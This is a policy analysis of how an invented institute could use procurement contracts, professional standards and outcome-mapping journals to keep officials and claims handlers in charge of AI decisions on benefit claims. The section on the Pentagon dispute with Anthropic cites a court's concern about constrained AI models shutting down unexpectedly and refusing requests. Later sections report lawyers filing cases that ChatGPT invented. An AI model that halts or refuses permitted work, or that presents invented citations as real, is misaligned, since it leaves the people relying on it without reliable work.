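A buyer can make logs, reversal, exit and human authority conditions of the contract because the developer wants the sale. Once a developer has built a decision log for one large agency, it can offer the same log to every insurer at little extra cost. The agency would then have made oversight cheaper for firms it has no dealings with, which is what is needed to address competitive delegation. But the developer might keep the log in a special version for government, and then nobody else would benefit.

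In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Albert Sanchez-Graells quotes Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which wanted government to use its purchasing power to raise suppliers' standards, and the Oxford Internet Institute, which expected the benefits to spill over into the wider industry. There is little evidence of this spillover. The lawyer Alex Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, reports that terms written for European public buyers are fast becoming a reference for private contracts. That suggests lawyers are borrowing the wording, but developers may not have changed their products.

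### Markers for the four agencies

For its four public agencies, the invented institute writes this outcome challenge:

The institute intends to see public agencies that can find out who or what decided each claim, reverse the decision, and leave a supplier without losing their records. These agencies would also let only officials refuse benefits, and would turn down a cheaper system that prevented any of this.

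It agrees seven progress markers with them at first.

| Grade | Progress marker | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Contract managers ask every bidder who can reverse a decision, and how long it takes | The tender, and bidders' written answers |
| Expect to see | Contract managers list what each current contract lets the agency reverse, export or stop | The agency's register of contracts |
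| Like to see | Claims officials reverse a batch of test decisions in each bidder's system before the agency chooses one | The tender's test conditions, and the evaluation report |
| Like to see | Contract managers reserve refusals of benefit for officials, and bar the supplier from changing that setting | The contract's specification |
| Like to see | Contract managers secure the right to stop using the software at any time and take the full decision log elsewhere, at a price fixed in advance | The contract's terms on termination and data |
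| Love to see | Contract managers reject a cheaper bid because it fails on reversal or exit | The award notice, and the scores behind it |
| Love to see | The four agencies agree common terms on logs, reversal and exit, and buy on them | A joint tender, or matching clauses in four contracts |

Rejecting a cheaper bid takes preparation. Suppose an agency gives 60 points for price and 40 for quality, of which 5 are for reversal. It awards the full 60 to the lowest price and reduces the others in proportion. One bidder asks for €10 million and meets the requirement on reversal, while another asks for €8 million and fails it. If both earn the other 35 quality points, the first scores 48 + 5 + 35 = 88 and the second scores 60 + 0 + 35 = 95. The agency then buys the system that fails the requirement, even though it asked about reversal and scored the answers honestly.

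To avoid this, the agency has to make reversal a pass-or-fail condition, and it usually has to announce that condition in the tender. The institute should therefore read the tender months before the award notice appears. The notice may give little more than the winner's name and price, so staff may also need to request the evaluation report. Two agencies sign new contracts in the institute's second year, so it has roughly the first year to influence what they ask for.

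### Model clauses and purchasing rules

An agency in the European Union could start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which cover record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. A first version appeared in September 2023, and the Commission's procurement community revised it in early 2025 to match the final AI Act. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. The lighter version still covers logs and human oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

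The clauses are voluntary. The Commission calls them a working document, not its official position, and leaves full responsibility with the buyer. They are still useful in 2026 because an agency can write oversight duties into a contract while the Act's high-risk rules are postponed.

American federal buyers have a firmer text, a draft clause circulated in March 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies use. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained much that the invented institute would want. It required suppliers to provide a means of human oversight and intervention, summarise the steps between input and output, and let agencies export their data in open formats. Suppliers also had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one.

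GSA published a narrower draft in June after objections from industry. It kept the duties on oversight, traceability and portability, as Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) notes. Sellers objected again, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) pointed out that most contractors do not run the model themselves and cannot compel whoever does to disclose its steps. An agency that buys through a reseller therefore also needs commitments from the developer, because the reseller may be unable to honour the agency's rights.

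The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model or a product that depends on one, and it overrides conflicting vendor terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use at any time, and that suppliers have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order.

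These terms help an agency leave a system more than they help it reverse the system's decisions. Suspending a system prevents further wrong refusals but doesn't help claimants it has already refused, and the cap on liability could leave the agency paying much of the cost of leaving. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. The structure is attractive because it combines notice of a new model with access to it and tests the buyer can run. The institute's marker on test decisions follows the same principle, since a bidder has to demonstrate reversal in a trial rather than just promise it.

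The UK government relied more on its buyers' judgement. Its March 2023 White Paper on AI proposed no new law or regulator, and called on public bodies to buy AI "confidently and responsibly". The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, published in early 2025, told them to be more agile and collaborative.

### The dispute over regulation by contract

In *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Sanchez-Graells of the University of Bristol argues that public buyers cannot do what the White Paper asked. Buyers lack digital skills, and the consultants they hire to fill the gap bring risks of their own. Buyers also struggle to specify what an AI system must do, and procurement rules limit how prescriptive they can be, so they fall back on standards that industry has written. They also have a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants the software to work through its backlog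 is poorly placed to protect the people whose cases are waiting.

The EU's model clauses for AI procurement illustrate the problem with standards. Sanchez-Graells reviewed the 2023 version article by article and called it "an empty regulatory shell". Its article on logs refers to the state of the art and to any existing standards. Its article on human oversight requires a system that people can oversee effectively, "as proportionate to the risks". It gives a useful minimum description of oversight, but the annex for the actual measures is blank. He suspects that most buyers will fill such annexes by citing a standard or asking bidders what they propose, so that the supplier in effect writes the rule. The few buyers with enough skill to do better would hardly need model clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he dismissed the 2025 revision as "really minor".

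He proposes an independent "AI in the public sector Authority", with its own technical staff and no commercial or political ties. It would certify industry standards before buyers could rely on them, and write its own where none was good enough. It would also license each use of AI before a public body deployed it, so the decision would no longer rest with the organisation that has the backlog.

British regulators heard some support for his diagnosis in autumn 2022, when the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings four of them together, held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers. The forum's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* records that some procurement teams asked vendors questions as basic as "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Some buyers could not interpret performance figures, and some vendors worried that competitors chose figures that made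 their own products look good. Vendors also withheld information they considered commercially sensitive, and complained that standard questionnaires were full of questions that did not apply to their products.

The workshops also produced suggestions that would not require a new authority. Agreed metrics would let buyers compare bids, templates would show vendors what to disclose, and independent auditors could check the answers. A group of 23 is small, and AI products have changed greatly since 2022, but contract managers who do not know what to ask are probably still common.

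In *Government AI adoption*, Felix-Anselm van Lier, a researcher at Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, argues that if nobody can foresee how a system will behave in use, a detailed contract gives only "an illusion of accountability". He favours formal-relational contracts, which set out how the two sides will share information, make decisions and revise their aims as they learn. The approach comes from other complex purchases, such as defence equipment and services to prevent homelessness. His team was still developing tools for it, so his case for using it to buy AI rests on a promising analogy with those purchases, without results from AI contracts.

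The two disagree mainly about what happens when a weak buyer keeps talking to a strong supplier. Van Lier expects both to learn. In Sanchez-Graells's account, the buyer already takes rules from the supplier, and each renegotiation would give the supplier another chance to get its way. Van Lier lists the gap in expertise among the problems his approach leaves open. The DRCF workshops lend him some support, since participants expected the buyer-supplier relationship to continue as the system and its setting changed.

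An agency buying AI for benefit claims should fix the contract terms on logs, reversal, exit and officials' authority over refusals at the outset, because it will have lost its leverage if it has to negotiate for them later. It can work out the rest with the supplier, such as which simple claims the software may pay and how it displays medical evidence. Fixed terms also suit outcome mapping because they are easier for an outsider to check than the quality of a relationship, which has to be taken largely on trust.

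The institute can also help with skills. Its two staff who work with agencies could help fill the blank annex on oversight with a sentence such as "An official can reopen a refused claim and restore payment within one working day, without contacting the supplier," which claims officials could then test. The conflict of interest is harder to remove. An agency head with 40,000 people waiting may accept every term and still press the supplier for more automation. Sanchez-Graells's authority would be an improvement here, but the agency would still need the contract, because a licence to use a system does not by itself entitle the agency to the system's logs.

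### When the buyer wants fewer limits

The most prominent AI purchasing dispute of 2026 began because the buyer found its supplier's terms too restrictive. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Department wanted Claude on an internal platform but objected to terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. It asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses" instead.

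In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the phrase. It refused, and on 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court found that the refusal had prompted the designation and noted that the department had cancelled its contracts with the company.

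The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, along with a government-wide ban, as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets the August ruling to mean that a customer may reject a vendor's terms but may not punish the vendor for holding to them. Even on that reading, a large buyer can make a vendor's limits expensive by buying elsewhere.

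The same demand appeared in civilian purchasing. GSA's March draft provided for human oversight, but it also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. By June GSA had limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppliers' objections had led to that change. The final clause also drops most of an earlier requirement for "unbiased AI principles", though a policy analyst quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) thinks it still leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

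The government's position has some merit. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the state uses a lawful tool, and no agency would want a supplier to switch off its benefit system over a disagreement. The invented institute itself wants agencies to be able to change the software's rules without the supplier's consent. The term "any lawful use" also permits delegation without requiring it, so a department could accept the term and keep people in charge by its own policy.

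A supplier's limit may be the only thing that keeps a person involved in a decision, and a buyer with enough money can have it removed. This creates a conflict between two sets of the institute's markers. The institute hopes that developers will refuse configurations that leave a customer unable to take a decision back. But where the law allows automatic refusals, an agency with a contract for "any lawful use" could insist on such a configuration, and its contract managers would still have met the marker on exit. If the developer then offered the same configuration to insurers, the agency's purchase would also have sped up delegation in the private market.

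The institute therefore adds an eighth marker for the agencies, graded "like to see": "Contract managers publish every request to a supplier to loosen a limit on automatic decisions, with the reason for it." The evidence would be in the tender or in later amendments to the contract. An agency could make such requests by telephone and publish nothing, so the institute should also ask the two developers what their customers have requested.

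## What to expect of professional bodies

A professional body's standard covers its members wherever they work, whereas an agency's contract binds only that agency and its supplier. The standard can therefore stop rival insurers from gaining an advantage by rushing their handlers, as long as all the insurers employ members.

A standard also gives an employee grounds to refuse. When a handler says there is no time to read a file, a manager may treat this as a complaint about workload. The manager has more reason to act if the handler could lose a licence for signing the file unread. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) include a reason to decline unethical acts among the recognised benefits of a code. They also recall that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to managers about the devices that cheated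 emissions tests, but did not go to the authorities. Support from an outside body might have made it easier for them to do so.

Professional bodies also influence what people learn. A body that sets the exams can require trainees to learn a skill even if their employers expect AI to take it over. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, says it expects AI to change the skills auditors need and how firms train and recruit them.

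### Licensing bodies and advisory bodies

How much a professional body can demand of its members depends on what they would lose by leaving. In the invented country, nobody may sign a disability assessment without a licence from the doctors' body. The actuaries' body can fine or expel members, but insurers need a member for only a few senior roles. The claims handlers' body runs courses and publishes guidance. About 40% of the handlers at the twelve insurers belong to it, and those it expels can keep doing the same job.

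The institute writes one outcome challenge for all three:

The institute intends to see professional bodies tell members which judgements about a claim they must make themselves, check whether members make them, and discipline those who do not. It also intends to see these bodies defend members who refuse to sign decisions they had no time to judge, and keep teaching people to assess a claim without software.

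The same progress marker can mean quite different things at different bodies, so the institute notes both meanings.

| Grade | Progress marker | At a body that can license or discipline | At a body that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Standards committees publish a list of judgements that members must make personally, with examples | A first draft of a rule it could enforce | Close to the most it can do alone |
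| Expect to see | Standards committees ask members every year how long they have to read a file, and publish the answers | Evidence for a rule on caseloads | Publicity, which may be its main way to press employers |
| Like to see | Governing councils write the list into the code of conduct | A breach can end a career | A breach can end a membership |
| Like to see | Education committees require trainees to assess claims without software before they qualify | Every new entrant has practised the skill | Only those who choose to qualify have practised it |
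| Like to see | Practice reviewers compare a random sample of members' refusals with the software's logs | Members have to cooperate, though their employers may hold the logs | Insurers have to volunteer |
| Love to see | Disciplinary panels penalise members who sign refusals unread, and members who set caseloads that make reading impossible, and publish the facts | Other members see what they could lose | The decision matters only if employers value membership |
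| Love to see | Officers defend members who refuse to sign, and pay for legal help if an employer dismisses them | The employer may struggle to find a licensed replacement | The body can pay for a lawyer, but the employer can replace the member with anyone |
| Love to see | Standards committees take a judgement off the list when tests show that members make it no better than the software, and keep a random sample for members to check | Members give up work that the rules had guaranteed them | Members give up little, because employers could already ignore the list |

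The list has to be specific, because advice to "use professional judgement" would meet the first marker in name only. For example, the claims handlers' body might reserve the decision on whether two medical letters contradict each other, and the actuaries' body might reserve any change to the rules that software uses to pay or refuse claims.

The disciplinary marker covers managers because a panel that punished only the person who signed would blame a handler with four minutes per file for a caseload someone else set. The marker will still not cover managers who are not members of the professional body.

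### Standards for surveyors and auditors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has made some rules on AI use binding on its members. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. Members have to follow every requirement that contains the word "must", while "should" marks good practice that they can replace with something equally good. RICS takes the standard into account when it decides whether a member acted competently. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) adds that the standard matters to the insurers who cover surveyors' mistakes, which may give firms a second reason to comply.

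Firms must keep a register of the AI systems that materially affect their services, much like the one the institute wants from insurers. When a surveyor relies on an AI system's output, somebody must record in writing whether the output is reliable, and a named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using it. When AI produces outputs in bulk, firms must check random samples instead.

RICS would therefore have met part of the institute's marker about the code of conduct, but the standard has gaps. Members decide whether AI has a material effect on their work, and they have to record their reasoning only if they decide that it does. A firm that decides otherwise leaves nothing to inspect, a problem similar to the one with New York's law on hiring software. Pullinger and Rowlands also name no judgement that a surveyor must make without AI, so a surveyor could comply by recording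 that outputs are reliable, without ever valuing a building unaided. They also don't provide for a surveyor whose employer insists on using an output that the surveyor distrusts.

In March 2026, the FRC issued guidance on how British auditors should apply existing rules to generative and agentic AI. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance creates no new auditing standards. In *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, the accountants' body ACCA reminded members that accountability for AI tools and audit quality had not changed. This makes clear who is accountable for a mistake, but auditors still have to decide how much work to delegate to AI.

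Firms cannot work this out well if they do not measure what AI does to the quality of their work. In 2024 the FRC asked Britain's six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that most had well-established ways of approving a tool, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Where firms monitored tools at all, they mainly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage licences. One firm reported usage against targets. A firm that has usage targets but no measure of quality may not notice when auditors trust a tool too much.

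Those findings are now two years old, and the firms were already working on better monitoring. In July 2026 the FRC reported that some firms had begun using generative AI for audit procedures and documentation, although its inspectors had seen only limited use in the past year's audits. The FRC plans a new review of how the largest firms control and monitor these tools.

Accountancy also shows that a professional body can inspect its members' work. ICAEW, which registers audit firms, made 375 monitoring visits in 2025 and reviewed work on 667 audits, according to its *Audit Monitoring Report 2026*. ICAEW's *Audit monitoring insights 2026* reports that the body closed more visits without follow-up action and referred fewer firms to its registration committee. The FRC in turn supervises the accountancy bodies. The invented handlers' body has no such legal backing, so its reviewers could inspect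 work only at insurers that let them in.

### An experiment on a code of ethics

In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading the code changed people's decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most based on real cases, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

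Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. In one, developers could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at work. About 84% of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of those who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of the others, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. Participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do under a real manager. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical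 decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

The experiment is better evidence about advisory codes than about licensing. Nobody in the imaginary company could lose a licence, and only 51 of the 105 professionals were familiar with the ACM at all. The experiment does suggest that the institute should expect little from a published list of judgements if nobody checks whether members follow it.

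None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would build software to cheat a test, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason for disciplinary panels to publish the facts of a case along with the rule that a member broke.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers provide evidence from real work. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two of them for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, later observed that the problem had persisted despite courts' standing orders, formal opinions and training courses on the ethical use of AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026),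 the American decisions in the database that involved a lawyer numbered 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

These figures show that guidance did not stop hundreds of lawyers from making a mistake they could have avoided by looking up a case. That is discouraging for the institute, because following its own list would be much harder for members, who would have to work more slowly than their employers want.

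But the figures do not show that the guidance had no effect, because nobody knows how many lawyers would have made the mistake without it. AI use was also growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases, and the database leaves out any that nobody noticed.

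The worldwide total is a poor measure of professional conduct because most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, over whom bar associations have no authority. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of his British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and their firms. Some entries are suspected or disputed cases.

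The number of cases per quarter has recently been falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The last figure will probably rise, because cases can reach the database late. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now holds 2,334, but only 1,390 of them date from those four quarters, so Charlotin seems to have since added more than 200 cases from before 2026.

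Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that the rate of legal hallucinations did not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. Fear of punishment may have helped too, but the counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

Judges, rather than professional bodies, imposed many of the penalties. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000, then referred the matter to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that the lawyer be found incompetent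 to practise.

Courts catch invented citations because the judge and the opposing lawyer both have reason to check them. A refused claimant seldom has a lawyer to check whether anyone read the file, so a professional body that waited for complaints would hear about very few cases where no one did. The marker on random samples therefore matters more to the institute than the marker on discipline, even though the institute grades it lower.

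### Safety or members' income

A professional body that wants a person to read every refusal is also asking insurers to employ its members. It may sincerely believe that claimants need them, or it may be presenting a defence of their income as a concern for safety. Pullinger and Rowlands give both kinds of reason in one sentence when they say they aim to secure "the public advantage of surveying" and "the future security of the profession". In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, RICS argues that AI can bring gains only if a surveyor's judgement frames the work and the surveyor takes responsibility for the result. This may well be true, but RICS would have a reason to say it even if it were false.

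The standard itself is only weak evidence of protectionism. It supports the use of AI, lets firms automate work in bulk, and puts most of the cost of compliance on surveyors and their own firms. A mixed motive also doesn't make a rule bad. For example, the rule that only surgeons may operate benefits both patients and surgeons.

The institute cannot observe a committee's motives, but it can write markers that would be hard for a body to meet if it cared only about income. The table compares two versions of what a body might do.

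| Subject | Raises members' income whether or not claimants benefit | Is hard to justify unless claimants benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Require a member's signature on every refusal | Require whoever signs, member or not, to explain the refusal to the claimant |
| Training | Make the course longer and more expensive | Test whether trainees catch wrong recommendations, and cut the parts of the course that make no difference |
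| Reserved judgements | Keep adding to the list | Publish test results for each judgement, and remove those where members do no better than the software |
| Discipline | Pursue outsiders who do members' work | Pursue members who sign without reading |

The marker on taking judgements off the list is the strongest test because members lose paid work when their body meets it. The body keeps a random sample for members to check, so that some people still know claims well enough to question the rules. But a body could use the need for practice as an excuse to reserve every judgement, so it should have to say how large a sample its members need and why.

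The body should not run these tests alone, since it could choose files on which its members do well. Insurers have the opposite incentive and may call any standard protectionist if it slows them down. The university group could choose the files, hide which answers came from members and which from software, and share the results with both sides.

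## Choosing strategies and recording what changes

The progress markers describe what partners should do, but the hypothetical institute still has to decide how its own staff will encourage them to do it. Three people work with the twelve insurers, which gives the institute about 600 working days a year for this work.

### The strategy map

Earl and colleagues sort a programme's actions into a six-cell grid called a strategy map. One row is for actions aimed at the partner itself, and the other is for actions aimed at its surroundings, such as the rules it follows or the views of its industry. The three columns are for causal actions, which produce something directly, such as a payment or a piece of research; persuasive actions, which spread skills or ideas; and supportive actions, which build a lasting relationship or network.

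The word "causal" can mislead, because a programme controls whether it delivers the research but not whether the partner then behaves differently. It has even less control over the results of persuasion and support, which depend mainly on the partner.

In the design workshop, each participant writes down seven to ten strategies, and pairs choose the best five from their lists. As the group discusses them, the facilitator places each one in its cell without showing anyone the grid. Earl and colleagues suggest hiding the grid at first because it is easier to explain once it contains the group's own examples. This also stops people from inventing an activity just to fill a gap.

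The institute's staff also add up the working days each activity would take. The table shows their first plan for the insurers and the plan they adopted after seeing the grid.

| Aimed at | Causal | Persuasive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer itself | Check a random sample of its refusals and give it the results: 0 days, then 100 | Train claims managers to interpret overturn rates: 120 days, then 80 | Visit every month while it changes handlers' permissions and caseloads: 60 days, then 180 |
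| The insurer's surroundings | Award a public mark to insurers whose refusals pass an outside check: 0 days, then 60 | Publish reports and hold an annual conference: 420 days, then 100 | Run a group in which claims managers compare test results: 0 days, then 80 |

The report, conference, newsletter and articles in the first plan all fall into one cell of the grid, although they looked varied as a list. That cell takes up 70% of the time. A head of claims could agree with the whole report and still expect the other eleven insurers to keep cutting handlers' time.

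Earl and colleagues allow empty cells, since some kinds of action won't suit a given partner. The three empty cells in the first plan were a problem because almost no activity supported some of the progress markers. Someone who writes a report can argue for smaller caseloads, but won't be at the meeting where an insurer sets next year's staffing. Someone who visits every month might be, or would at least hear about the meeting in time to send figures. The group of claims managers also lets insurers find out what their rivals really do, although the institute should take advice on competition law before it brings them together.

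A team can still hide that it relies too heavily on reports. In the manual's examples, preparing a report for a particular partner is a causal action, while publishing one for a wide audience is persuasive. The institute could therefore fill an empty cell by addressing its report to one insurer. To catch this, it should also total the days it spends writing across all cells.

### Keeping the journals

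The institute records what the insurers do in an outcome journal and what its own staff do in a strategy journal. The strategy journal covers the resources and activities that went into each strategy, what they produced, how well they worked and what needs following up. Earl and colleagues suggest different evidence for different columns of the map. Staff can count the outputs of causal actions, but for persuasion they need to describe how people responded, and for a long supportive relationship a story works best.

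The performance journal covers the programme's health as an organisation. It tracks eight practices, including looking for new ideas, asking frank outsiders for feedback and trying things that might fail. The institute picks two or three actions to monitor, such as asking a former head of claims twice a year what the industry says about the institute.

This is an invented entry from the outcome journal:

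| Field | Entry for one insurer, month 18 |
|---|---|
| Progress marker | Heads of claims let handlers overturn a refusal without a supervisor's approval |
| What changed | Handlers gained this power in March |
| Who and what contributed | A claimant's lawsuit, two senior handlers who complained, and five visits from the institute |
| Evidence | The software's permissions, and separate interviews with three handlers |
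| Unanticipated change | Managers now send the hardest files to the handlers who overturn most |
| Reversal | In May the insurer restored supervisors' approval for claims above €20,000 |
| What the institute will do | Ask for overturn rates above and below €20,000 |

The manual's worksheet has a field for unanticipated change, but none for a marker that a partner once met and no longer meets. The institute adds one because competitive pressure can undo a change within months. Without this field, the record could show a rise from two insurers to five but omit that one of the original two had dropped out. The Outcome Mapping Learning Community also advises programmes to learn from what has not changed or has "changed backwards".

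Most of these entries are self-assessment. Earl and colleagues report that, in IDRC's experience, staff often judge themselves more harshly than an outside evaluator would. But Polvi and Turner (2025), in *How to evaluate partnership and whole of government approaches to development*, see a high risk that people who contributed to a change will overstate their part in it. Self-criticism is probably easier when the main purpose is to learn, but the institute's funder treats the journals as its main evidence, so the staff have a reason to be generous in their assessments. Each marker should therefore have at least one source outside the institute, such as the software's logs, the handlers, the charity's file of refused claims or the university group's tests.

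Handlers' answers about how much time they have can be unreliable. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) discusses research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI, into claims that AI makes public services more productive. Some studies behind those claims asked staff how much time AI had saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. People are also poor at estimating how they use their time. The invented institute should let handlers report that they have less time per file than before, and compare their answers with the logs. Parker also describes managers of social workers who implied they might use the time saved by transcription software to increase caseloads. The invented institute's caseload marker is meant to detect such increases.

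Earl and colleagues suggest a monitoring meeting every two or three months. If meetings are further apart, people remember only the highlights, and if they are closer together, the slow pace of change can discourage everyone.

### Scoring the twelve insurers

Step 9 of the manual gives a scale for rating each marker when the number of partners is fixed. In its example, a marker rates "high" if 80–100% of partners meet it, "medium" if 50–79% do and "low" if fewer do. A team can instead rate the quality of the change, so that "high" means a partner has taken specific action towards the outcome and "low" means it has ignored the goal or worked against it. A passive partner then rates "medium". That would be too high for an insurer that does nothing while its software takes on more decisions, so the institute uses percentages.

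Before the first rating, the team records which partners already meet each marker.

Suppose the institute follows one marker from each grade.

| Grade | Progress marker | Month 6 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Heads of claims keep a register of what the software decides | 6 of 12 (50%, medium) | 11 of 12 (92%, high) |
| Like to see | Heads of claims let handlers overturn a refusal without a supervisor | 2 of 12 (17%, low) | 5 of 12 (42%, low) |
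| Love to see | Heads of claims publish how many refusals no handler had examined | 0 of 12 (0%, low) | 0 of 12 (0%, low) |
| | Average | 22% | 44% |

The institute could truthfully report that the average has doubled to 44%, even though no insurer has met the deepest marker and five of the eight gains came from the easiest one. The average would also be 44% if six insurers kept a register, five let handlers overturn refusals and five published their figures, which would be a much greater change. If every insurer met the first two markers and none met the third, the average would reach 67%.

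The ratings for the middle marker have the opposite fault. They are "low" both times, even though three more insurers now let handlers overturn a refusal, which matters a great deal to those handlers.

Earl and colleagues also let teams turn the outcome journal into a score out of 100, but only to follow a partner over time. A score of 43 is meaningful only alongside the partner's earlier scores, and they warn against comparing partners with very different markers or starting points. The institute should show its funder all three rows of the table and omit the average. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports similar advice from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants researchers to report ranges and variation as well as headline numbers.

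### What the institute may claim

By month 18, eleven of the twelve insurers keep a register. Suppose the institute then checks twelve smaller insurers it has never worked with and finds that eight of them keep one too.

If the institute's partners would otherwise have behaved like the smaller insurers, about eight of them would have a register anyway, so the institute could have made the difference at about three. Even that number is uncertain because there are so few companies. If the institute had picked its twelve partners at random from all 24 and had no effect, they would still lead by this much about one time in six.

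The institute also did not choose the insurers it worked with at random. Large insurers may keep better records because they have more lawyers, and the comparison would then overstate the institute's influence. It would understate that influence if the smaller insurers copied the larger ones. A warning from the insurance regulator could also have prompted all 24. The institute should ask the smaller insurers when and why they started their registers.

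The institute can fairly say that eleven of its partners keep a register, that most insurers it never worked with also keep one, and that it probably helped some partners start sooner or keep a fuller list. It should name those partners and describe what happened at each, without claiming that it brought registers to the industry.

The comparison also helps the institute decide what to do next. If insurers are adopting registers without its help, it can stop spending time on registers and move to the marker on overturning refusals, after checking how many of the smaller insurers meet that one. The institute might have learned more by working with six insurers, chosen by lot, in the first year and adding the other six in the second. This would have made the comparison fairer, although some of the effect would probably have reached the second group early because rivals watch one another.

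### How often to review the plan

Earl and colleagues give the example of a 36-month programme that concentrates on some partners for the first 18 months and then plans for the rest. They also recommend occasionally reviewing a programme's whole logic, from its vision to its strategies, with help from outsiders.

Eighteen months is a long time to go without reviewing a plan about AI, given how fast delegation grew at Anthropic in 2026. Insurers may move more slowly, but a new release from either developer could change what the software does at every insurer in the same week.

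The institute updates its journals every three months and reviews the logic of its plan every six months. It also holds an extra review whenever a developer gives its software more authority by default, an agency prepares a new contract, or a relevant law changes. When a new model is released, the institute checks each progress marker.

| Progress marker | After a new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
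| Heads of claims let handlers overturn a refusal without a supervisor | Keep | It concerns a person's power, whatever the software can do |
| Heads of claims take a type of claim back when the software refuses valid claims | Keep | Better software may make this rarer, but the insurer still needs to be able to do it |
| Heads of claims keep a register of what the software decides | Keep the wording, check every entry | The new model may make decisions that nobody has listed |
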